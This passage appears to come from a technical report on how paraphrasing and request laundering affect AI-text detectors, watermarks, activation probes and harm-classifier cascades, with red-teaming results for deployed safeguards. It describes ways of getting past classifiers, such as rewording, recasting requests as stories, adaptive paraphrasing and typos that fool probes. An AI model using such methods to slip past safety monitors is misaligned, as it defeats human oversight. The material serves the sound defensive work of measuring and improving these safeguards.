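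An invented example shows how paraphrasing can raise AUROC while a strict threshold catches fewer machine texts. Suppose seven of ten machine texts score above every human text, and the other three score above only half of the human texts. AUROC is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and a strict threshold catches seven of the ten. Paraphrasing makes the scores more alike. One of the top seven texts drops below the threshold and the bottom three rise, so that these four now score above 85% of the human texts. AUROC rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, but the threshold catches only six texts.

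The real data fit this pattern. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of machine text more uniform. Binoculars also gave low scores to plenty of machine text, so those scores had room to rise. On unaltered documents, its AUROC was 1.000 for text from ChatGPT but 0.430, worse than guessing, for text from MPT, an older open model.

The apparent gains in AUROC disappeared when the human text was paraphrased as well as the AI text. For Binoculars, AUROC was then 0.81, lower than before any paraphrasing, and the threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones. The study tested 99 combinations of detector and alteration, covering eleven alterations. AUROC rose in 22 of them when only the AI text was altered. When both texts were altered, it rose in none and fell significantly in 39.

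The most extreme case involved invisible characters. Inserting them into machine text raised one detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996, so a study that altered only machine text would have found the detector nearly perfect. But the same detector also flagged 98% of human documents that contained the characters. Removing them before scoring restored normal performance, which suggests that the detector had been responding to the characters rather than to who wrote the text.

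Flagging a paraphrased human text is less clearly a false alarm. When DIPPER rewrites a person's essay, it chooses many of the words, so a detector that flags the result is partly right. The 14% figure for Binoculars is a serious problem for a university that forbids AI-written essays but allows AI editing. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether AI was used at all.

Light rewriting by a small model can make machine text easier to recognise. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 200 AI-written answers from each of two collections, lightly at first and then more heavily, and scored the results with five trained detectors. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection, for example from 0.953 to 0.995 for a detector based on the language model BERT. The researchers attribute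 this to the rewriter adding its own patterns to those already in the text. Heavy rewriting lowered AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten combinations.

Baidya and colleagues compared every version with the same unaltered human answers, so some of the gain might have vanished if the rewriter had also rewritten the human text. They also counted detections at a cutoff of 0.5 instead of a fixed false positive rate. One detector gave human answers in one collection an average score of 0.85, so that cutoff must have flagged most of them. The study is good evidence that a small rewriter leaves a recognisable style, but weaker evidence about how well a detector would use that style.

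Paraphrasers built for evasion still succeed: Shill and Nandi cite one, trained against several detectors, that reduced average detection at 1% FPR to 0.1%.

### Why a watermark in word choice fades and returns with length

A watermark should be harder to lose by accident, because the developer knows exactly what to look for. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues studied the best-known design, the *green-list watermark*, in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule uses the preceding token to mark a share γ of the vocabulary as "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. A reader doesn't notice, but anyone with the rule can check whether each token was green when it was chosen and count those that were.

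In ordinary text, about γ of the tokens are green by chance. If a text of *T* tokens contains *s* green ones, the test statistic is

z = (*s* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

which measures how far the count exceeds chance. With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 100, then z is about 8.2, which practically never happens by chance.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark signal in two ways. It replaces green tokens with words that are green only at the chance rate. And because the preceding token determines the green list, a surviving token still counts as evidence only if the one before it survived too. If a paraphrase kept 60% of tokens at random, it would keep only 36% of adjacent pairs. Real paraphrases keep more pairs because they tend to keep whole phrases, such as names and technical terms.

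As long as some of the signal is left, more text makes it detectable again. The expected excess of green tokens grows in proportion to *T*, while the random variation grows only with √*T*. If each token is still more likely than chance to be green by a fraction ε, the expected score reaches a threshold z after

*T* = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. The table applies this to γ = 0.25. At these lengths, the test catches about half of such texts.

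| Green tokens left in the text | Tokens needed at 1% FPR | Tokens needed at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 16 | about 55 |
| 35% | about 100 | about 340 |
| 30% | about 410 | about 1,360 |
| 27.5% | about 1,620 | about 5,460 |
| 25% (chance) | never | never |

Halving the signal that survives paraphrasing quadruples the amount of text needed to detect it, so longer text helps a great deal after a mild paraphrase but very little after a thorough one.

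Kirchenbauer and colleagues' measurements follow the same pattern. After paraphrasing by DIPPER or GPT-3.5, AUROC stayed above 0.85 for passages of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages that were 600 tokens long before paraphrasing. The researchers also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages, with prizes for removing the watermark. The students weakened it more than either model did, but the test still detected it after about 800 tokens on average, at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. By the formula, that corresponds to roughly 32% green tokens, compared with 25% by chance.

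AUROC again overstates how well detection would work in use. In a 2026 test of the same kind of watermark, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.91 after DIPPER paraphrased the text, but it detected only 45% of the watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also compared watermarks with retrieval, which did at least as well on paraphrased text. The watermark did better when the machine-written passages made up a small part of a longer human document. The extra human text makes the whole document less similar to anything in the retrieval database, while the watermark test can search for the stretch of text with the strongest signal.

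Later designs still have the same basic limit. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a watermark of this family, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most signals tied to individual tokens. *PURA* (2026) hides an identifying number in the text and reports recovering over 98% of its bits after four kinds of adaptive rewriting, but in texts of 5,000 tokens, a length few chatbot answers reach.

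*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measures both detection and false positives, which most watermark studies don't do. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the text, detection fell to 34.9% for one watermarked model and 57.0% for another. But the test flagged at most 1.1% of innocent text that had gone through the same paraphraser, compared with 14% for Binoculars. The watermark's secret rule explains the difference. A detector may mistake a paraphraser's habits for machine authorship, but a paraphraser that doesn't know the rule can favour the marked tokens only by chance.

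### Watermarks tied to meaning

If paraphrasing changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, a developer can try to put the signal in the meaning. Two 2026 papers do this, one using the meanings of tokens and the other the meanings of sentences.

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with related meanings. At each step, a secret key and the clusters of the preceding tokens determine the next token's cluster, and the model picks a token from that cluster according to its usual probabilities. When a paraphrase swaps a word for a synonym, the new word often belongs to the same cluster, so the evidence of the watermark survives. The method is designed so that, averaged over keys, the model produces each token exactly as often as it would without a watermark.

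At a 1% false-positive rate, the *PASA* test detected all the unaltered text. After DIPPER had replaced many words and reordered the text heavily, the test still detected 53.8%, compared with 31.0% for a green-list watermark. (The paper's prose gives 58.8% instead of 53.8%, but both are well above 31.0%.) The advantage shrank quickly when Ai and He increased the number of clusters beyond 500, because a synonym then usually falls into a different cluster and the method again behaves like a watermark in word choice.

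Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, work with whole sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and a secret key selects a random direction **ω** in the same space. For every sentence, the language model writes 64 candidates. The method keeps the one that brings the running sum of the sentence vectors, **A**, closest to the secret direction. To test a text, the developer computes

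Z = (**ω** · **A**) / |**A**|

For a text unrelated to the key, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so the developer can calculate how unlikely a high value would be by chance. Reordering the sentences doesn't change the sum, so it can't affect the result. Rewording a sentence shifts its vector only a little if the meaning stays the same.

The researchers compared two versions of their method with 12 others on 500 news articles, using three small models. The second version, SEMFIELD-PL, can push the text in either direction along **ω**, whichever suits the first sentence better. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B. The last column shows the rates after a model with 27 billion parameters rewrote the whole document with instructions to avoid the original words.

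| Watermark | Signal tied to | Unaltered | DIPPER | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Tokens | 99.6% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID (Google) | Tokens | 99.8% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SAMARK | Sentence meaning | 86.2% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| SEMFIELD | Sentence meaning | 97.2% | 87.6% | 71.4% |
| SEMFIELD-PL | Sentence meaning | 99.6% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

After a full rewrite, the three watermarks tied to meaning were at least five times as detectable as the two tied to tokens. The ranking among the three is less certain because SEMFIELD-PL led SAMARK by 15.8 points on this model but by only about 2 points on each of the other two, a difference too small to establish reliably with 500 articles. Gumma and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, and the rewriting models had no access to the watermark key or the detection test.

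A theorem in *PASA* shows what a signal in the meaning costs. Suppose a rewriter can turn a text into any other text with the same meaning. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model, given a certain prompt, produces a text with meaning *k*, and let α be the highest FPR that the developer accepts. If the watermark leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve is

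the sum over all meanings *k* of max(*p*ₖ − α, 0)

With 100 equally likely meanings and α = 1%, this sum is 0, so perfect detection is possible in principle. With 50 meanings, the sum is 50%. With only one possible meaning, it is 99%, and the test catches 1% of marked texts, the same share of unmarked texts that it flags by mistake. A watermark that survives every paraphrase must therefore lie in the model's choice of what to say, which requires a prompt that allows more than one meaning.

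Such methods work well for news articles, because a story can continue in many ways, but poorly for questions with one correct answer. For the film service, "How does the film end?" leaves almost no room for a signal in the meaning, while "Write me a review of the film" leaves plenty.

### Recognising the rewriter

A service could use these tools to defend against laundering without judging harm, by trying to recognise that a machine reworded the request. Baidya and colleagues' result makes this more plausible, since a small rewriter appears to leave patterns of its own. The reworded request also goes straight from the rewriter to the service, so any watermark in it would still be intact.

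Users of an open model control how it generates text, so they can leave out a watermark that depends on a special way of choosing tokens. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, therefore train the watermark into the model's weights, so that ordinary use produces marked text. Their method, OpenMark, trains a small second network alongside the language model, which takes an embedding of the ten preceding words and determines which tokens to favour next. The signal depends partly on the meaning of the context, but it still lies in the choice of individual tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified 92% of unaltered 200-token passages from a model with 8 billion parameters.

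This is not yet a workable check on requests. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenMark's test caught 71.5% of 50-token texts and 30% of 25-token texts, and many requests are that short. People also modify open models, which can weaken detection. After 1,500 steps of further training on mathematics problems, detection fell from 92% to 17%. Removing a model's refusals also changes its weights, though perhaps by less.

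The third reason, which would hold even if detection were perfect, is that many people use AI models to write or polish harmless requests, especially in a language that isn't their own. Machine wording is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a filter that treated it as strong evidence would make the same mistake that Karne's retrained classifier made with indirect wording.

### What carries over to harm classifiers

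Paraphrasing can change who wrote a text, which detectors and watermarks test for, but a useful paraphrase has to keep the content that harm classifiers check. Suppose the film service answers "The captain drowns", and another model changes this to "The sea takes the captain in the final scene." If a watermark test no longer attributes the sentence to the film service, it has failed to trace the text, but its result is arguably right because the other model wrote this version. A classifier that no longer flags the sentence as a spoiler is wrong, because the sentence gives away as much as before.

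The sizes of these drops in detection therefore don't carry over to the safeguards of stronger models. Developers design word-choice watermarks to leave the meaning unchanged, so a user can remove them without losing anything. Someone who launders a request can also remove trigger words without losing anything, but not the content that makes the answer useful.

A harm classifier can recover more of what it loses to rewording than a watermark can, even when the losses are similar in size. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 lost most of its detections when requests were worded indirectly, much as the green-list watermark lost most of its own after a full rewrite. But retraining took one of Karne's classifiers from missing most of the indirect requests that the guarded model answered to catching most of them. No retraining could do the same for the watermark, because the rewritten text no longer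 contains most of the signal.

Longer text can help a watermark detector recover from paraphrasing, but a company can't expect it to help a harm classifier in the same way. Each additional token from a watermarked model adds a little evidence, so a watermark too weak to detect in one paraphrased paragraph may be detectable in ten. A harmful request can be a single sentence, and surrounding it with harmless text adds no evidence of harm.

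The testing methods carry over better because they don't depend on what a classifier detects. Guard models' verdicts also flip when text is paraphrased, so researchers face much the same measurement problem.

Fixed thresholds matter in both fields. A company that judged Binoculars by AUROC would conclude that paraphrasing had improved it, although it was catching less AI text. The threshold also has to suit the kind of text the classifier will receive. Xue and colleagues set a threshold that flagged about 1% of 200-token human texts. When they applied the same method to a smaller model, the threshold for 200 tokens flagged 8.2% of 50-token human texts and 22.4% of 25-token ones. Chatbot requests vary at least as much in length, so a classifier with an overall FPR of 1% may have a much higher FPR at some lengths.

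The most useful lesson for studies of harm classifiers may be to alter the harmless texts as well, because few of them do. If researchers reword only the harmful requests, a classifier can do well by recognising the rewriter's style, just as one detector appeared near-perfect because it responded to invisible characters. A fair test needs both harmful and harmless requests, each in the original wording and as reworded by the same model. The reworded harmless requests would show whether the classifier detects harm or merely rewording, and how many ordinary people would be blocked for polishing a request with an AI model.

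A single paraphrase is a weak test. Krishna and colleagues used one per passage and noted that an attacker with access to a detector could do better by trying several. Xue and colleagues measured how much this matters for OpenMark:

| Rewriting of 200-token passages | Green list, detection at 1% FPR | OpenMark, detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 25% | 32% |
| Three paraphrases in succession | 12% | 17% |
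| The least detectable of eight versions, chosen with the private test | 0% | 3% |

The last row assumes more access than a real user would normally have. Someone who launders requests doesn't see a classifier's scores but does learn whether each request was blocked, which is weaker feedback. The company can also notice blocked attempts and close the account. A real user's success rate is probably between the single-attempt and adaptive rates, so a study that reports only the single-attempt rate will make a classifier look too strong.

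Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing as a defence, reasoning that an attacker can control a document's wording but not what the defender's paraphraser will do to it. They reworded each document five times and scored the new versions instead of the original. This lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser had overwritten the traces of authorship that the detector needed. This negative result should not carry over beyond AI-text detection.

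Unlike an authorship detector, a harm classifier relies on a text's content, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. A company could therefore restate each request in plain words before classifying it. The failure of authorship detectors on paraphrased text is no evidence against doing this. However, a safeguarded model might refuse to restate harmful requests, so the company might need an unrestricted model for the rewriting too.

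## Defences that judge meaning instead of wording

Rewording works on a classifier because the classifier has to judge the wording the user chose. A company can avoid this by restating each request in plain terms before classifying it. It can also have the classifier judge more than the request, such as the answer or the safeguarded model's internal activity. These methods come closer to judging meaning, but developers still train them on examples, so they can learn shortcuts too.

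### Restating a request before classifying it

If a user asks the film service, "What has become of the captain by the time the credits roll?", a model that restates requests might turn this into "The user wants to know how the film ends", which even a classifier trained only on blunt requests could recognise. The restating model, rather than the classifier, then has to cope with varied language.

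Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested a close relative of this idea, in which one model writes a sentence about what the user is trying to achieve and then gives its verdict. Human annotators wrote such sentences, with harm labels, for 1,275 difficult prompts. The researchers had picked these because an earlier classifier put their probability of being harmful between 35% and 65%. They used the annotations to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and measured the results with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

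F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The model's average F1 across five public test sets rose from 0.749 to 0.792 when it learned to imitate the annotators. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, produced 0.818 when the reward depended on the format and the correct label, and 0.836 when it also depended on whether the stated intent matched the annotator's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 with no special training. Both versions trained by reinforcement learning state an intent, so the difference between their scores measures the value of stating it faithfully.

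F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which tests whether classifiers overreact to alarming words, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. It fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.863, on WildGuardTest, which includes many harmful requests with cover stories, so the improvement didn't come from catching disguised requests.

The imitation-trained model's errors suggest why disguised requests are hard to classify. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful requests that it labelled safe, often because its sentence about the user's intent repeated the request's cover story. If a user claims to need the film's ending for a lecture on shipwrecks, a restatement that accepts this claim would be "The user is preparing a lecture on shipwrecks." A classifier would be more likely to pass that than the original request.

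A correct restatement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. A model trained by reinforcement learning with both rewards corrected 71 of the imitation-trained model's false alarms on ToxicChat. In six of these, the two models stated nearly the same intent but gave opposite labels. The imitation-trained model had apparently identified the intent but based its label on keywords in the request, which it could do because its input still included the original text. A company could give the classifier only the restatement, but then the classifier couldn't use the original to correct a mistake.

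Restating adds little delay. The imitation-trained model took about 5 milliseconds per prompt, and the best model took about 25 because it also writes out its reasoning. The benefit against laundering is harder to judge. Ferrao and colleagues didn't compare different wordings of the same request or hold the false-positive rate constant, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss in Karne's experiment restating would recover. The labels are also uncertain. Annotators who labelled the same prompts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), and for 28% of the prompts the human labels differed from those in the original dataset.

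### Judging the answer together with the request

An answer can contain information that is missing from the request and from any restatement of it. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built scores the prompt alone, then scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens the model writes, and can stop the answer partway through. Scoring the whole conversation lets it interpret the answer in light of the question. For example, "He does not survive the storm" could be about anyone, but after a question about the captain it reveals the story's ending.

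The researchers ran their existing input classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange without specially training it for this. This cost 50% more than using the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers, because a larger model now read the answers.

As described earlier, testers found fewer serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier than in the older pair. They also needed more time to find an attack that drew answers to all eight test questions. Four attacks did this against the older pair, and by the testers' own estimates these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The two systems guarded different models, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to have mattered much.

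### Screening everything cheaply

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running a capable classifier on all of them wastes money. A *cascade* runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage per exchange, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *e* the share that the first stage escalates, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

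The table sets *c*₂ to 1 and applies this to the two cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built.

| First stage | Its cost | Share escalated | Average cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second stage reads everything) | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Small language model | about 0.33 | about 10% | about 0.43 |
| Activation probe | almost 0 | about 5.5% | about 0.055 |

In the cascade with a small language model, the first stage uses 77% of the compute, so reducing that stage's share offered the largest saving. Replacing it with a probe cuts the average compute to about an eighth, which matches the saving the researchers report.

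Their main result is a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the single exchange classifier. Updating the second-stage classifier reduced compute by a factor of three, independently of any cascade. The first cascade reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the formula predicts, and the probe by a factor of about 8. The older pair of classifiers used less compute than the exchange classifier, so the reduction compared with that pair is about 29-fold.

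A cascade also makes it harder for rewording to succeed. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic but the whole system refuses only 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges is refused. Users don't notice an escalation, so the first threshold can be much looser than the last.

Under the bell curves from the film-service example, a classifier limited to flagging 0.05% of harmless traffic would catch about 24% of laundered exchanges. If it could escalate 5.5% of harmless traffic, it would send about 84% of laundered exchanges to the second stage. The other 16% would get through regardless, and the final detection rate would depend on how well the second stage handles reworded text.

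### What an activation probe reads

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose its next words. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token *t* = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations at that token, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

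Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If an answer opens with a harmless description of the ship and ends with the drowning, the label "spoiler" covers every token, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag descriptions of ships. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and giving the highest-scoring stretches the most weight in training. The probe can then score the opening as harmless, as long as it flags the ending. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

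The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, because their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

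For escalated exchanges, the final system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier both score exchanges on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means an even chance of harm. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1 (invented scores), the final score is 0.65, which is a probability of about 66%. The classifier alone would give 27%. A rewording that misleads the text classifier can therefore still fail if the probe responds strongly enough.

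### What the red-teaming tested

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the final system (red-teaming), with rewards of up to $35,000. The testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that draws out answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. No method worked on all eight questions.

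If this system and the older pair of classifiers were equally strong, testers would still find at most one weakness in this one about 15% of the time, so the result favours the new system but does not prove that it is stronger. The result also depends on the testers' skill. The paid testers found no universal method against the earlier cascade with a small language model, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

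The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the first generation's 0.38% but slightly above the rates that Cunningham and colleagues report for the single exchange classifier (0.038%) and the earlier cascade (0.036%). The system that uses the least compute therefore doesn't have the lowest refusal rate.

All eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the red-teaming provides little evidence about other subjects. The testers could use any method, and the results don't separate attacks that only reworded a request from other attacks. The researchers also didn't compare different wordings of the same requests, or measure how often the system flags harmless requests that an AI model has reworded. The system's performance against a laundering stage is therefore unmeasured.

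### Whether probes escape the dependence on wording

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence a model's output much more easily than its internal activity. But a probe can fail even when the activations represent a request's meaning correctly, because it learns whichever features of the activations separated its training examples, and these may reflect wording.

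In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven open models. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes classified new examples from those collections with over 98% accuracy, but detected only 0% to 43% of the requests in two harmful collections they hadn't been trained on. A simple method that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, with 84% to 100% accuracy.

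In a further test, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly, depending on the model and collection. When GPT-4o paraphrased some of them to remove the typical phrasing of harmful requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

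Training on a single pair of collections makes such shortcuts likely, because almost any difference in style is enough to tell the two apart. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 168,440 prompts from 29 collections. The more varied data evidently helped, but AUROC still fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, when they left a whole collection out of training and tested on it.

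The study mainly examines ordinary typing errors. A probe that read only the last token of the user's message detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. With about three small typing errors per message, it detected 85.4%. Misses therefore rose more than fivefold, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A language model that compared the original and altered messages judged the intent unchanged in about 95% of pairs.

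David and colleagues traced the loss to a brief disturbance in the activations. A typo sharply changes the activations' direction at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. They therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the probe there. This reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6, whereas training on text with typos reduced it only to 3.7.

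Having the probe read more tokens also helps, but how much depends on where the typos are. A probe that averaged over the whole message lost only 0.3 points when the typos were close to the end, but 16.8 points when they affected every second word. These results show that a probe can miss a request that the underlying model still interprets correctly, but they don't measure laundering, because fluent rewording contains few typos.

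In the study closest to laundering, Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings shaped the probes that Google has since deployed. For one test set, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro recast each plain attack request as part of a story, and they checked automatically that the model's response to it was actually harmful. They kept each probe's threshold the same for plain and recast requests. The table compares probes with general models instructed to act as classifiers.

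| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Recast attacks missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Same design, using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.1% | 23.0% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 11.4% |

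Recasting at least doubled the share of attacks that each classifier in the table missed, and raised it almost fivefold for the selected probe. That probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, so they would have looked equally good in a test without recast requests.

The two classifiers that missed the fewest recast attacks also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe did, so some of their advantage over the probe may come from flagging anything about security more readily. The rewriter was a capable safeguarded model, and a weak unrestricted one might produce stories that preserve less of the original request.

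How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens matters as much as what it has learned about each token. The simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts because the harmless text lowered the average. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of these attacks, although it was trained only on shorter prompts.

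Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by sending about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which beat either classifier alone. A cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost still beat Flash, although the error bars are wide and many overlap. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

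A probe can also appear to resist rewording if it flags anything with an unusual format. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes checks for this, such as testing whether a probe responds to particular tokens or to template length, and measuring false positives on harmless requests under matching conditions. If a probe blocks both harmful and harmless requests set in the same story, it has probably learned to recognise the story.

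### Deployed safeguards and the harmless requests they block

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session may contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. It also includes requests that Anthropic intended to divert, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

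Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity safeguard with the same two-stage design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model then helps decide what to block. On a test that asks models to build software exploits, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It took an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300, so it often couldn't detect the purpose until some of the work was done. The test used openly harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how well the safeguard detects the same tasks when they are carefully worded.

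Other tests did involve attempts to evade the classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal method. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, whether or not they used one of 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards. Developers can train classifiers on public techniques, so this result is weaker evidence about wording the classifiers haven't encountered.

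Some of this resistance comes from blocking more than the harmful requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests, but as a deliberate safety margin they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones.

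A wide margin is a strong defence against laundering because hiding a bad purpose is no longer enough. If the film service declined every question about the captain, a user couldn't learn the captain's fate by phrasing the question innocently. The user would have to hide that the question was about the captain at all, and the reworded question would probably lose its meaning. But the service would also turn away someone who only wanted to know which actor played the captain.

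Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a different technique.

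Anthropic initially set an even wider margin for biology, with Fable 5 diverting almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. The system still diverts professional work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

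If the old classifier had diverted 1,000 biology requests, the new one would divert about 150. Most of the other 850 were presumably harmless, but the narrower margin also makes it easier for a harmful request that resembles a harmless one to get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use research, but it published no detection rates from before and after the change, so it is unknown whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests, or how many more.

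OpenAI's system also starts from the subject of a request. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns a high-risk area such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it too. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a refusal rate on live traffic to compare with Anthropic's 0.05%. The false-positive rates in Google's study come from test sets.

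Anthropic writes in its August announcement about biology that much work remains to refine its classifier safeguards and that some false positives are inevitable.

### A measured repair in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They screen orders with software, much of which looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern could escape such software. After its developers patched it, the software caught on average 97% of the redesigned versions judged most likely to work.

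A protein's sequence corresponds to a request's wording, and its function corresponds to the request's meaning. A redesigned protein that no longer works is like a reworded request that no longer asks for anything harmful, so missing it does little damage. The researchers report detection for the versions most likely to work, which avoids overstating the software's failures by counting harmless misses. To measure laundering, studies of AI safeguards would likewise need to report detection for the rewordings most likely to keep the harmful meaning, along with the false-positive rate before and after the repair.

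The parallel is limited because a prediction that a protein will work can be wrong, whereas a researcher can often check whether a reworded request still draws a harmful answer by sending it to a model. The 97% also may not hold for proteins redesigned with later tools, just as a classifier trained on one style of rewording may miss another. The nearest equivalent for harmful requests is Karne's retrained classifier, which caught most of the indirect requests it had previously missed. That experiment used an open classifier, and no company appears to have published a similar before-and-after comparison for a classifier it has deployed.

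## What no single-message filter can catch

The defences described so far mostly check one exchange at a time. Such a classifier could recognise every rewording and still miss some harm, because a user can combine individually harmless answers into something harmful. Theorists have also proved that no filter can classify every text correctly, although their proofs don't rule out filters that work well in practice.

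### Why no filter can be perfect

Models write computer programs as well as prose, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Suppose the film service must not supply any program that prints a film's ending, and a user asks for one that performs a long calculation and then prints the ending. The program prints the ending only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that classified all such programs correctly would also determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

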